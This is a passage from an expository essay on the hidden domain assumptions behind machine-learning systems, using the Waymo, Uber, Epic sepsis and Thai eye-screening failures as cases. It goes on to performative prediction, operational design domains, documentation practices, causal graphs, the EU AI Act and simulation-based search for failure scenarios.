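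In November 2026 Waymo was ordered to stop driving on California freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then stopped using freeways throughout the country, having driven on them in five of its 13 areas. Roadworks move lanes and barriers, so a false assumption about the layout of the road is an obvious possible cause, but the company's brief explanation doesn't establish that. By staying off freeways, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which an automated system is meant to work.

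### How people found out

People on the spot could see the failures in Thailand and San Francisco because the machine stopped and left a person to deal with the result. A nurse in Thailand knew at once that the system had rejected her photograph. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes bystanders posting videos of stranded cars and the mayor texting Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine at 5:46 p.m. But people saw only part of the failure. A driver stuck behind one stalled car had no way to know that hundreds of requests were waiting in a queue.

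When the model misses a sepsis case, a nurse sees no alert, just as with a patient who doesn't have sepsis. False alarms are noticeable, but doctors expect some from any warning system. The scale of the problem became clear only when researchers used tens of thousands of records to determine independently who had had sepsis, then compared the results with the alerts. By then, hundreds of hospitals were using the model.

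In Tempe, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with cars in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. That count makes other drivers look like the main danger. The rule that discarded an object's history could go unnoticed as long as the operator took over or the pedestrian got out of the way. Outside investigators went through the data second by second only after someone had died.

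### False assumption, bad model or bad management?

Blaming a failure on D is informative only if D is about the environment and R would have held with the same model had D been true. Without those limits, almost any accident could be blamed on a false assumption, such as "the model works" or "the company is competent". The table applies this test to all four cases and compares the failure of D with two rival explanations.

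| | Would R have held if D had been true? | With a better model? | With better management? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Largely, with clear photographs and fast uploads | Partly, since some photographs lack the detail | Probably, if a trial in ordinary clinics had come first |
| Sepsis alarm | Unknown | Unknown | Local testing would have exposed the problem |
| Uber test car | Yes | Yes, with a stable label | Yes, with an attentive operator |
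| Waymo blackout | Probably | Yes, if cars seldom needed confirmation | Yes, with more staff or an earlier suspension |

A false assumption about the environment (D) best explains the trouble in the Thai clinics. The model graded clear photographs well and, as its designers intended, rejected many of the unclear ones. Taking the photographs in a dark room would have prevented much of the trouble. "Poor integration" describes the same fault, because integrating the model would have required finding out what photographs the clinics could take.

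The cause of failure is least certain in the sepsis case. Michigan's results could come from a model that predicts the wrong label well, one that suits other hospitals better, or one that was never very good. To tell these apart, someone would have to test the model at Epic's original hospitals using Michigan's definition of sepsis, and at Michigan using Epic's. For a hospital deciding whether to switch the alarm on, the low sensitivity matters more than which explanation is right.

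A false D explains why the Uber car's software predicted the wrong path, but organisational failure explains more. An unstated assumption is harmful because nobody thinks to check it, but Uber was already training its operators for jaywalkers. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan, and nobody was responsible for comparing what the operators knew with what the software allowed for.

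Koopman considered the stalled Waymo cars an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). This explanation differs from the one from D mainly in where it draws the boundary of the machine. If the machine is the car, the remote staff belong to its environment, and the car's designers relied on a false statement about how quickly they would answer. If the machine is the whole taxi service, the staff are part of it. An outage that darkens many traffic lights at once is an ordinary fact about cities, and the service lacked the capacity to cope with it. Waymo employs the staff and decides how many cars to run, so the wider boundary is fairer when assigning responsibility. The narrower boundary is more useful to the engineer who writes the rule for dark traffic lights, because that engineer has to know how long a car can safely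 wait for an answer.

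## What happens when a model's predictions change the world it was trained on?

The statements in D must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is operating, so writing them requires a forecast. Jackson points out that if the forecast is wrong, D is false. He considers traffic patterns and people's habits and skills notoriously hard to predict. Uber's fallback in Tempe depended on one such habit, the operator's attention to the road.

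Developers usually collect training data before a system is installed. The volunteers whose falls the watch's developers recorded had no finished watch to rely on. A man who owns one may feel safe enough to climb a ladder again, and may then fall in a way the recordings don't include. The developers couldn't have recorded such falls earlier, because he climbs the ladder only once he has the watch. Developers rule out such effects when they assume that the training and deployment distributions match. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that most AI research makes this assumption without stating it. Developers measure progress on fixed test sets, which don't change when a system improves.

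### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) stated the problem mathematically. It defines a performative prediction as one that influences the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and so charges her a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction helps to make itself true. A prediction can also make itself false. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service whose prediction of a clear road attracts enough drivers to fill it.

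Learning theory normally assumes a single distribution p that produces the data whatever the model does. In performative prediction, each model has its own distribution. If θ stands for the model's parameters, p_θ is the distribution of cases that results when people use that model. Its average loss on those cases is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from p_θ

Here z is a case, which consists of an input and its outcome. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases that arise. A test on old records measures only the effect on predictions, because those records were collected under an earlier model or no model.

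Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. They collect cases while the current model is in use, fit a new model to them, deploy it and repeat. A model is a stable point if this procedure returns the same model:

θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from p_θ*

In other words, no other model does better on the data that arise while this one is in use.

### A road that drivers avoid

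Suppose an app predicts the driving time on a certain road. Without the app, the drive takes 50 minutes. Once the app publishes a prediction, some drivers avoid the road if it looks slow, and the true time becomes 50 minutes minus half the predicted time. After each round, the developers retrain the app to predict the time they last measured.

The developers first predict 50 minutes, the travel time in the old data. Drivers stay away and the road takes 25 minutes. The developers then predict 25, drivers come back and the road takes 37.5. The next predictions are 37.5 and 31.25. The error halves each time, and the predictions approach 33.3 minutes, where the prediction matches the resulting travel time because 50 − 33.3/2 = 33.3.

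Now suppose drivers react three times as strongly, so the true time is 50 minutes minus 1.5 times the prediction. The drive takes at least 10 minutes even when the road is empty.

| Round | Weak reaction: predicted | True | Strong reaction: predicted | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 37.5 | 10 | 35 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 31.25 | 35 | 10 |
| 4 | 31.25 | 34.4 | 10 | 35 |

With the strong reaction, the app alternates forever between predictions of 10 and 35 minutes and is always wrong by 25 minutes. A prediction of 20 is a stable point because it would come true (50 − 30 = 20), but retraining doesn't lead there. Even if the app starts at 21, its next predictions are 18.5, 22.25 and 16.6, each further from 20 than the last.

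Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition under which retraining settles:

ε < γ/β

The number ε measures how strongly the world reacts to the model. Changing the model's parameters by one unit moves the distribution of cases by at most ε, measured as the smallest average distance the data points would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The number γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β measures how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss. Retraining settles if the world reacts weakly enough compared with how firmly the data determine the model. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

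For the road, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1. ε is 0.5 for the weak reaction and 1.5 for the strong one. Developers can work out γ and β from the loss function, but ε measures how strongly drivers react to the predictions, so it belongs in D. The theorem also requires a loss that always curves upwards, which neural networks generally don't have. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing.

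On this road, a simple fix is for the developers to move the prediction only halfway towards the latest measurement. The prediction then goes from 50 to 30 to 20 and stays there. This works because drivers push the true time in the opposite direction to the prediction. It would not help if the prediction were self-fulfilling and had an equally strong effect.

### A correct prediction can still be a bad one

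Economists argued about such forecasts long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1928 Oskar Morgenstern declared economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can come true if the outcome depends on it without jumps. On a square plot of outcome against forecast, an unbroken line from the left side to the right must meet the diagonal, where outcome and forecast are equal.

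But a forecast can come true without benefiting anybody. If R is that an ambulance can get down the road within 30 minutes, a stable prediction of 33.3 minutes is exactly right, but R fails. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data that developers collect there never contradict the model. Those data also don't show what would have happened under a different model.

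Minimising the performative risk instead doesn't solve this. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the model with the lowest performative risk can differ from the stable one, and their formulas also apply to the bank. Suppose it has two equally large groups of applicants, of whom 70% and 30% would default if it predicted 50% for everybody. For every 10 points a prediction is above or below 50%, the true rate moves 2 points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which are then the true rates. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 83% and 17%, and the true rates become 77% and 23%. The exaggerated predictions make the outcomes more one-sided and therefore easier to predict, but they harm the riskier group by raising its default rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

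A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people it assigns a 70% risk have the outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can be calibrated on the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible performative risk.

### When treatment changes the records

Hospitals use predictions to change outcomes, so a useful medical model will usually be performative. Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive in intensive care with a certain pattern of readings, and 400 of them die under ordinary care. A model predicts a 40% risk of death for these patients. The hospital's alert threshold is 30%, so doctors are alerted and step in, and only 200 die. When developers retrain the model on that year's records, it predicts a 20% risk, which is below the threshold. The alerts stop, 400 patients die the next year, and the model trained on those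 records predicts 40% again.

No prediction is stable here, because any prediction above 30% leads to a death rate of 20% and any lower prediction leads to 40%. The outcome jumps at the threshold, so Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon's argument doesn't apply. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated this kind of feedback using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the resulting treatment worked. They compared models at a fixed sensitivity of 90%, so a loss of specificity means more false alarms for the same share of deaths predicted.

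- After one round of retraining, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.
- A model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% if the developers built it after the hospital had started using a different model, which predicts kidney injury.
- When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

The second result is the most awkward for a developer, who may know nothing about the kidney model, because its effects are already in the records and look like ordinary facts about patients. Vaid and colleagues used real patient data but simulated the doctors' reactions, and a hospital rarely knows in advance how its doctors will respond. They tested only yes-or-no predictions from tables of admissions data, and within those limits they found no updating method that worked in every case.

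### Better accuracy and worse survival

In those simulations, feedback reduced the model's accuracy, so measuring accuracy would at least reveal a problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes models that harm patients yet appear as accurate as before, or more accurate.

In a hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It fits a model to past records to predict who will live another six months, then treats only the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so the model ranks patients who have them low and they lose the therapy, even though these are the tumours that respond to it.

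The following figures are invented, with 100 patients in each group. They assume that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Everybody treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| Alive after six months, fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy shortens the lives of 20 patients by months and helps nobody live longer. Yet the AUC, the measure that Epic reported for its sepsis model, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more. If R is that patients live at least as long as before, the model fails R even though its AUC improves.

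A model's AUC can also fall because the model helps patients. If a hospital starts to treat patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack and the treatment works, their risk falls towards everybody else's, so the AUC drops. A drift monitor that tracks the AUC would issue a warning for this beneficial model but not for the harmful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect might explain the low AUC in the Michigan sepsis study. That would require the alarms to have led doctors to prevent sepsis, which the Michigan counts don't establish.

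They also prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes. Either doctors treat everyone as before, or the changes in treatment make no difference to the patients who receive them. A model that improves survival must therefore lose its calibration. In the table, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% now do. A hospital could take that gap as a sign of harm, but a new drug or a different mix of patients could also cause a gap.

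The proofs cover a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody. Simulations with moderate treatment effects also produced harmful models, and the AUC of some rose by more than 0.1. These results establish that stable accuracy is not evidence for R, but they don't show how often hospitals use harmful models like these, because they involved no real patients.

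### What developers can do, and what it costs

One remedy is to put the reaction into D, replacing "the road takes 50 minutes" with "if the app predicts ŷ minutes, the road takes 50 − 0.5ŷ minutes". The new assumption is true for every prediction the app might make, so publishing one no longer makes D false. Developers who assume the relationship is a straight line need only two rounds of data to find it. A prediction of 50 gave 25 minutes and a prediction of 25 gave 37.5, so they can calculate the stable point, 33.3 minutes, and publish it in the third round.

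*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* takes a related approach for predictions about individuals. The 2022 paper treats deployment as an intervention and assumes that the model affects a person's outcome only through the prediction itself. A model normally gives the same prediction to people with the same features, so its records may not separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. According to the paper, the two can be separated in three settings, which are when the predictions contain random variation, when the deployed model is overparameterised (it has more parameters than it needs to fit the data), and when its outputs are discrete, such as "high risk" and "low risk". Adding random variation gives some people worse predictions. With discrete outputs, developers can compare people just above and just below a cut-off, but they have to assume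 that the two groups would otherwise have had similar outcomes. People's reactions to predictions can also change. Drivers may stop believing the app after it has misled them for a month, and Trivedi and colleagues add that institutions and other companies' algorithms also adapt.

Another remedy is to hold out some cases from the model's influence. The hospital could hide the alerts for a random 5% of patients and retrain the model on their records. Of the 1,000 patients with the dangerous pattern, 50 would then receive ordinary care, and about 20 of them would die each year instead of 10. The estimate of their death rate would also be rough, because 50 patients give a 95% margin of about 14 points either side of 40%, which extends below the alert threshold. For the traffic app, holding out individual drivers would not work, because they sit in the same traffic as everybody else. The developers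 would have to switch it off for the whole city on randomly chosen days.

Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need to record when they use a model. This is cheaper and denies nobody treatment. Developers can then identify the affected records, but they still can't tell what would have happened to those patients without the model.

The most direct remedy is to measure R itself. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or other carers get access to the model, then compare outcomes for the two groups of patients. This avoids confusing the model's effect with other changes, as a comparison of outcomes before and after deployment can. In the radiotherapy example, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 385 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that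 fall, and about 39,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting a fall of one percentage point. Randomising carers instead of patients raises both numbers, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. The researchers must also wait six months for the last results, and if the developers retrain the model in the meantime, the trial will have tested a version the hospital no longer uses.

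## Can the assumptions be written down?

Many of the assumptions that failed in practice can each be stated in one sentence, such as "nurses can nearly always take a clear photograph" or "the cars will not all request help at once". Anyone who had written them down could have asked whether they were true. Engineers and lawmakers have proposed several kinds of document for recording such assumptions, and makers of automated vehicles already use one, the operational design domain (ODD).

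### The operational design domain

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions a driving system is designed to operate in. These can include weather, geography, time of day, and whether certain traffic or road features are present. J3016 is a set of definitions, so it leaves the choice of conditions to the manufacturer, but the levels depend on the ODD. When a Level 3 system is about to leave its ODD, it has to alert a person to take over. A Level 4 system has to reach a safe state without help, and only a Level 5 system has no ODD limits.

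ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives the ODD a common structure with three headings. An invented entry for a driverless shuttle bus might look like this:

| Heading | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Town streets with a 30 mph limit, dry or wet | Tram tracks, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Rain up to 7.6 mm an hour; daylight or street lighting | Heavier rain, snow, fog |
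| Dynamic elements | Own speed up to 25 mph; pedestrians crossing anywhere | Parades and marches |

Each line limits what the company promises. R, that the shuttle carries its passengers without hitting anybody, has to hold only while the street and the weather match the middle column. The ODD therefore belongs in D, but it differs from a fact such as gravity because somebody has to keep the shuttle inside it. If the shuttle has a rain sensor, engineers can put the rain limit into S by requiring that no trip start when the sensor reads more than 7.6 mm an hour. Without a sensor, the company has to assume that a dispatcher will check the weather, and van Lamsweerde calls this kind of assumption an expectation.

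An ODD also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't list. The table, for example, has no entry for hail. If unlisted conditions count as inside the ODD, the company has promised that the shuttle can handle hail. If they count as outside, the shuttle has to recognise hail, and every other unlisted condition, so that it can stop. Uber's written conditions for Tempe didn't cover where people walk, so they left open whether the car had to handle a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

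The ODD also affects what safety figures mean. California's reporting rules required companies to record how often their test cars disengaged from automated driving. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such figures can't be used to rank companies, because each company chose its own routes and conditions. A company that tests on quiet streets can report fewer disengagements than a rival with a better system on busy ones. They propose an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators state their assumptions before making comparisons. The contract covers the capability of interest, the event being counted, how many chances it had to occur, the deployment domain, how the data were produced and what is being compared with what. This is a position paper, and nobody has yet shown that such contracts lead to better comparisons.

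### Moderate rain

Meteorologists usually call rain moderate if between about 2.5 and 7.6 mm falls in an hour. That definition suits a rain gauge, but the shuttle's pedestrian detector receives images. Suppose the company has 20,000 training images of moderate rain, all taken by day. At night, headlights and shop signs reflect off the wet road. These conditions satisfy every line of the ODD, but the training data contain nothing like them.

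The detector may also work well outside the ODD. Rain at 9 mm an hour is excluded, for example, but daytime images may look much like those at 7 mm.

| | Similar cases in the data | No similar cases in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Moderate rain by day: the shuttle runs, with evidence behind it | Moderate rain at night: the shuttle runs without evidence |
| Outside the ODD | 9 mm an hour by day: the shuttle stays in the depot unnecessarily | Snow: the shuttle stays in the depot, as it should |

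A shuttle that stays in the depot unnecessarily costs the company some fares, but one that runs without evidence may hit somebody. To rule out running without evidence, the satisfaction argument also needs the premise that the data cover every condition in the ODD well enough.

Mattioli and colleagues suggest working towards this premise by deriving a data set specification from the ODD. Engineers list the ODD's attributes, such as rain, light and type of road user, and collect samples that cover the range of each one. They also specify which data are mandatory and what checks the data must pass.

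With three levels of rain, two kinds of light, five road layouts, four speed bands and six types of road user, the shuttle's engineers have 720 combinations to cover. Suppose they collect 72,000 images from ordinary driving, an average of 100 per combination, with moderate rain in 2% of the images, night in 25% and a wheelchair user in 1%. If these occur independently, only about four images show a wheelchair user in moderate rain at night (72,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 3.6). That is too few to cover the 20 combinations of layout and speed, so the engineers would need to stage the missing scenes.

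Even complete coverage of the listed attributes can miss factors that aren't on the list. For example, reflections on the road affect the detector, but the ODD doesn't mention them. Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that so many factors can influence a model that a valid test might need millions of samples in the worst case.

### Datasheets, premises and checklists

Outside the car industry, developers more often describe the data and the model. A datasheet records where a data set came from, who labelled it and what it is suitable for. A model card records a model's intended uses, test results and limits. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) finds that good examples of both can contain substantial information relevant to requirements. It suggests using them to check whether a model or data set suits the system that will contain it.

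A datasheet for the fall detector might record that 40 volunteers aged 20 to 35 fell onto mats from a standing position. The reader has to infer the domain assumption that elderly wearers fall in the same way. A requirement on the data comes closer to stating D. For example, "The recordings must include 200 slides from chairs by people over 75" specifies what the developers must collect. It also implies a belief about how wearers fall, which a nurse can correct if it is wrong.

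Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, note that popular documents such as datasheets and model cards contain no direct questions about assumptions. They propose writing each assumption as a premise that supports a stated target, and sorting the premises into three groups. For the watch, the target could be "the watch detects wearers' falls", with these premises:

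- **What the target means:** a slide from a chair counts as a fall.
- **Whether the chosen action is appropriate:** recording volunteers on mats is an acceptable substitute for recording real falls.
- **How the action achieves the target:** a model fitted to these recordings will recognise the falls of elderly people.

Linking each premise to a target shows the reader what goes wrong if the premise is false, which a bare statement such as "the data are representative" does not.

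Checklists are meant to help people who don't know what to write. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) presents PerSpecML, a list of 59 concerns under five headings: system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. A team works through a template of questions, writes an answer wherever a concern applies, and rates the concern as desirable, important or essential. Several concerns lead directly to domain assumptions. "Context" covers the circumstances in which the system will operate, "completeness" covers whether the data contain enough observations of every situation the model will encounter, and "performance degradation" covers the loss of accuracy as the world changes.

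Fourteen practitioners at Americanas, a Brazilian e-commerce company, used PerSpecML to specify two systems from scratch, one that classifies products and one that recommends them. Thirteen strongly agreed that it was useful and twelve that it was easy to use. These are opinions, mostly from novices. Nobody counted the assumptions the teams found with PerSpecML or compared that number with what they would have found without it. One experienced data scientist doubted that the resulting specifications were clear enough yet.

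A checklist supplies topics, but the team still has to think of the assumptions. Under "completeness", the watch's developers could answer that they have 2,000 recorded falls and move on. A geriatric nurse would ask how many of those were slides from chairs. Villamizar and colleagues added domain experts to their list of recommended participants only after practitioners had tried an earlier version of the checklist.

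### From a causal graph to requirements on data

Heyn and colleagues propose using a causal graph to record how facts about the world connect, before anyone collects data. An arrow from one quantity to another means that the first directly affects the second. Two quantities can be correlated even though neither affects the other, because a third affects both. For example, sunrise raises the temperature and starts birds singing. A model could learn to predict warmth from birdsong, and would then fail in a place with no birds.

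The proposal has four steps:

1. Engineers write down the causes and effects they already know about, starting from the requirements and the context of use.
2. They draw these as a graph, including quantities that no sensor measures.
3. They look for paths that produce misleading correlations and work out which quantities would block them. These become requirements on the data and the model. The same analysis, called d-separation, also yields pairs of quantities that must be independent if the graph is right.
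4. They check that the graph has no loops and that they can measure the quantities they need. If not, they add a sensor or find a substitute.

The mathematics behind the graph is a way of splitting up a probability distribution:

p(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ p(Xᵢ | PAᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ. The joint distribution is a product with one factor for each quantity, which gives the distribution of that quantity given its direct causes. This helps by dividing the uncheckable assumption that the training and deployment distributions match into smaller assumptions. For example, moving a machine to a colder building changes the factor for room temperature but should not change the factor for how room temperature affects the machine.

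The worked example is a Siemens device that clamps onto an electric motor and has to raise an alarm when the cooling system is faulty. The requirement specifies the ODD only as indoor use. Two Siemens engineers and two researchers drew the graph over three workshops in the second half of 2022. The engineers knew that a cooling fault heats the rotor, which changes its electrical resistance and so its magnetic flux. They also knew that a broken fan blade reduces the airflow and makes the motor vibrate. Because the device is on the outside of the motor, room temperature affects its temperature reading.

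The graph revealed two misleading paths. A broken blade can cause both vibration and a cooling fault, so a model might learn to treat vibration as the fault itself. A sudden change in room temperature can also alter the surface temperature of a motor that has nothing wrong with it. The requirements followed from these paths:

- The training data must include mechanical faults that cause vibration without a cooling fault.
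- They must include cooling faults at different room temperatures, and typical sensor noise.
- The model must not diagnose a cooling fault from vibration alone, and must accept temperature and magnetic flux as inputs too.

The data on vibration without a cooling fault break a correlation that exists only because of how the cases arose. The scans of healthy adults that were missing from the Covid-19 collection would have done the same.

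A monitor can also check the graph while the device is in use. If the graph is right, vibration and room temperature are independent, so the monitor can track their correlation and raise an alarm when it becomes too strong. With 400 independent pairs of readings, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.1 only about one time in 20. If fan blades start to crack in cold rooms, the correlation will rise, but if they crack in both cold and hot rooms, it may stay near zero even though the assumption is false.

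At least one condition on the list doesn't test the world, because any model that receives only the three sensor readings satisfies it automatically. This condition is that the model's output doesn't depend on room temperature once those readings are fixed. Heyn and colleagues suggest a related test, triggering faults at different room temperatures to see whether the detection rate stays the same. That is a good test of a different condition, because changing the room temperature also changes one of the readings.

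A causal graph has one clear advantage over a list, where leaving something out implies nothing. Leaving out an arrow between two quantities amounts to a claim that neither directly affects the other, which people can dispute only if both quantities are in the graph. Heyn and colleagues leave open how engineers can tell when a graph contains enough knowledge. They call their work a vision and have not measured whether the requirements improved the Siemens model.

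### What teams write down in practice

For *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues surveyed practitioners between January and April 2022 and received 188 complete responses from 25 countries. Of the 171 people who answered the question about documentation, 37% recorded requirements in notebooks, which are files that mix code, results and notes. About 17% said their projects didn't document requirements at all. Project leaders and data scientists each handled the requirements in more than half of cases, while requirements engineers did so in 11%. Aligning requirements with data was listed among the most difficult tasks by 57%.

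The paper gives these percentages with margins of a fraction of a point, which can't be right for 171 people. In a random sample of that size, the margin would be about seven points either way for the notebook figure and six for the 17%. The sample wasn't random either, since most responses came from the researchers' own countries. The survey also asked about requirements in general, so a project that documented its requirements well may still have written down none of its assumptions.

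More recently, Mothilal and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners directly about assumptions. Most looked for assumptions only after something surprised them. One team went back to the data when a model's results were suspiciously good. Some noted assumptions offhand in change logs, and a couple had seen dedicated "assumptions trackers", though one participant said these mostly held simple descriptions. Many said that assumptions are forgotten if nobody records them at the time. A lead data scientist admitted to treating the safety reports that accompany language models as just "terms and conditions".

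For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), Wang, Groth and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025, including four compliance specialists at audit firms. Teams usually wrote datasheets and model cards after the fact, and these soon went out of date. Software recorded what had changed between versions of a model but not why. One data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report. An engineer said he could only show auditors "what we tested last month, not what happened in every step".

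Both sets of interviews are small and rely on what people chose to tell the researchers. But their findings agree, and Wang and colleagues interviewed people with experience of regulated work, so less regulated teams probably document no more than these people do. None of these studies compared later failures between projects with written assumptions and projects without them.

### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

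European Union law will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to record some of their assumptions. Under Article 10 of the Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), providers' data practices must cover "the formulation of assumptions", in particular about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The data sets must also reflect, as far as the intended purpose requires, the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system.

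The clause on assumptions is well suited to the problem with Epic's sepsis model. A provider would have to state the assumption that a billing code for sepsis means the patient had sepsis, and a doctor could then object. The clause on the setting would apply to the dim photographs from Thai clinics. Neither clause covers how a system may change its own setting. Article 15 covers feedback loops, but only for systems that continue to learn in use, so it excludes a model that developers retrain and release again each year.

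These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

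Providers may need the extra time. Wang and colleagues found that practitioners knew the AI Act much less well than the EU's older data protection law, and no organisation in their study had a unified set of tools for testing bias that would satisfy Article 10. Some teams saw legal approval as a single hurdle, after which they were "free to do whatever we want" until the next big review. A domain assumption can become false between reviews even if nobody changes the system, as happened with Waymo's growing fleet.

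### The assumptions that nobody thinks of

People write down the assumptions they notice, but the most damaging ones are often those that nobody noticed, so a written list may omit the assumptions that matter most. No reviewer would have listed "pedestrians cross from right to left" for the braking system that Bennaceur and colleagues tested. Even after a literature review and trials of two versions, PerSpecML still left out the fact that models get worse as the world changes. This was added after a data scientist at Americanas pointed out that specifications typically ignore it.

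That last example also counts in favour of lists, because everyone who uses PerSpecML now benefits from that one person's remark. And "nobody noticed" often means only that nobody on the design team did. Uber's test operators regularly met jaywalkers. Thai nurses knew how bright their rooms were, doctors knew that they order antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis, and San Francisco's dispatchers had failed to get help from Waymo's hotline six months before the blackout. These facts are easier to pick out with hindsight, but in all four cases somebody already knew enough to contradict the assumption, and writing it down would have given them a chance to do so.

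A partial list also gives tests and monitors specific targets, which a general assumption like "the data are representative" doesn't. For example, most of the fall detector's alarms will be real only if at least 1.04% of the sudden movements it examines are falls. The makers can put one person in charge of checking this assumption and decide in advance to make the watch less sensitive if the share is too low.

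The list also helps when an unlisted assumption fails. R is supposed to follow from D and S. If R keeps failing while the machine meets S and every listed assumption holds, the list is incomplete, and the engineers know to look for a missing assumption instead of a bug. With a learned component, they need to see enough failures to rule out chance, because even a good model makes some errors.

The reply has limits. People could not tell from a list whether the watch relies on the jolt of a fall or on the stillness afterwards. That depends on the trained model, not on anything a nurse knows, so finding out takes tests. A list can also protect the company more than the user. The makers of the watch could print "detects falls from a standing position" in the manual, which would be accurate and make clear who bears the risk. But an elderly man who slides out of his armchair would still get no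 help unless somebody added falls from chairs to the recordings.

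## Can testing and monitoring find the assumptions that were missed?

The makers of the watch could test whether it relies on the jolt of a fall by trying it on slow slides from an armchair, but only if one of them thinks of that case. To depend less on such foresight, engineers can use a program before release to search a simulator for conditions in which the system fails. After release, they can monitor whether the system's inputs or its mistakes have changed.

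### Searching for conditions that break R

Bennaceur and colleagues used a framework they call REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail) to find their braking system's trouble with pedestrians moving from left to right. Engineers who follow it search for conditions in which R fails, work out what the failures have in common, and repair S, R or D. Then they search again, because a repair can cause new failures.

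The search starts from a grammar, a set of rules for composing scenarios. Each scenario has an actor, a behaviour and an environment, such as a child in dark clothes crossing from the left in light fog. A program composes a batch of scenarios, runs them in a driving simulator and gives high scores to those that end in a collision, late braking or needless braking. It then combines and alters the high scorers to make the next batch. This evolutionary search concentrates its runs near known failures, whereas random sampling could use most of its runs on uneventful drives.

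In symbols, θ stands for one choice of attributes and D(θ) for the world with those attributes. The program looks for a θ such that

D(θ), S ⊬ R

One collision is enough to show this, but a run in which the car stops shows much less, because the same scenario may turn out differently next time.

Listing attributes takes less foresight than listing assumptions, because an engineer can include crossing direction among the things that vary without suspecting that it matters. But someone still has to supply the attributes. The experiments varied pedestrian size, clothing, distance, direction and weather, and Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that a dog in the road, or a pedestrian interacting with a cyclist, would need a larger grammar. A woman pushing a bicycle, as in Tempe, might need one too.

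### Filtering out impossible crashes

A program that searches for collisions will also find ones that no car could avoid. A car at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop even if it brakes immediately at 7 m/s², so it will hit a pedestrian who steps out five metres ahead. REAL therefore passes a scenario on for analysis only if R fails and the scenario is admissible, meaning that it is physically plausible and lies within the safety bounds and operating conditions that the engineers have written down. Bennaceur and colleagues call failures in admissible scenarios valid and other failures spurious.

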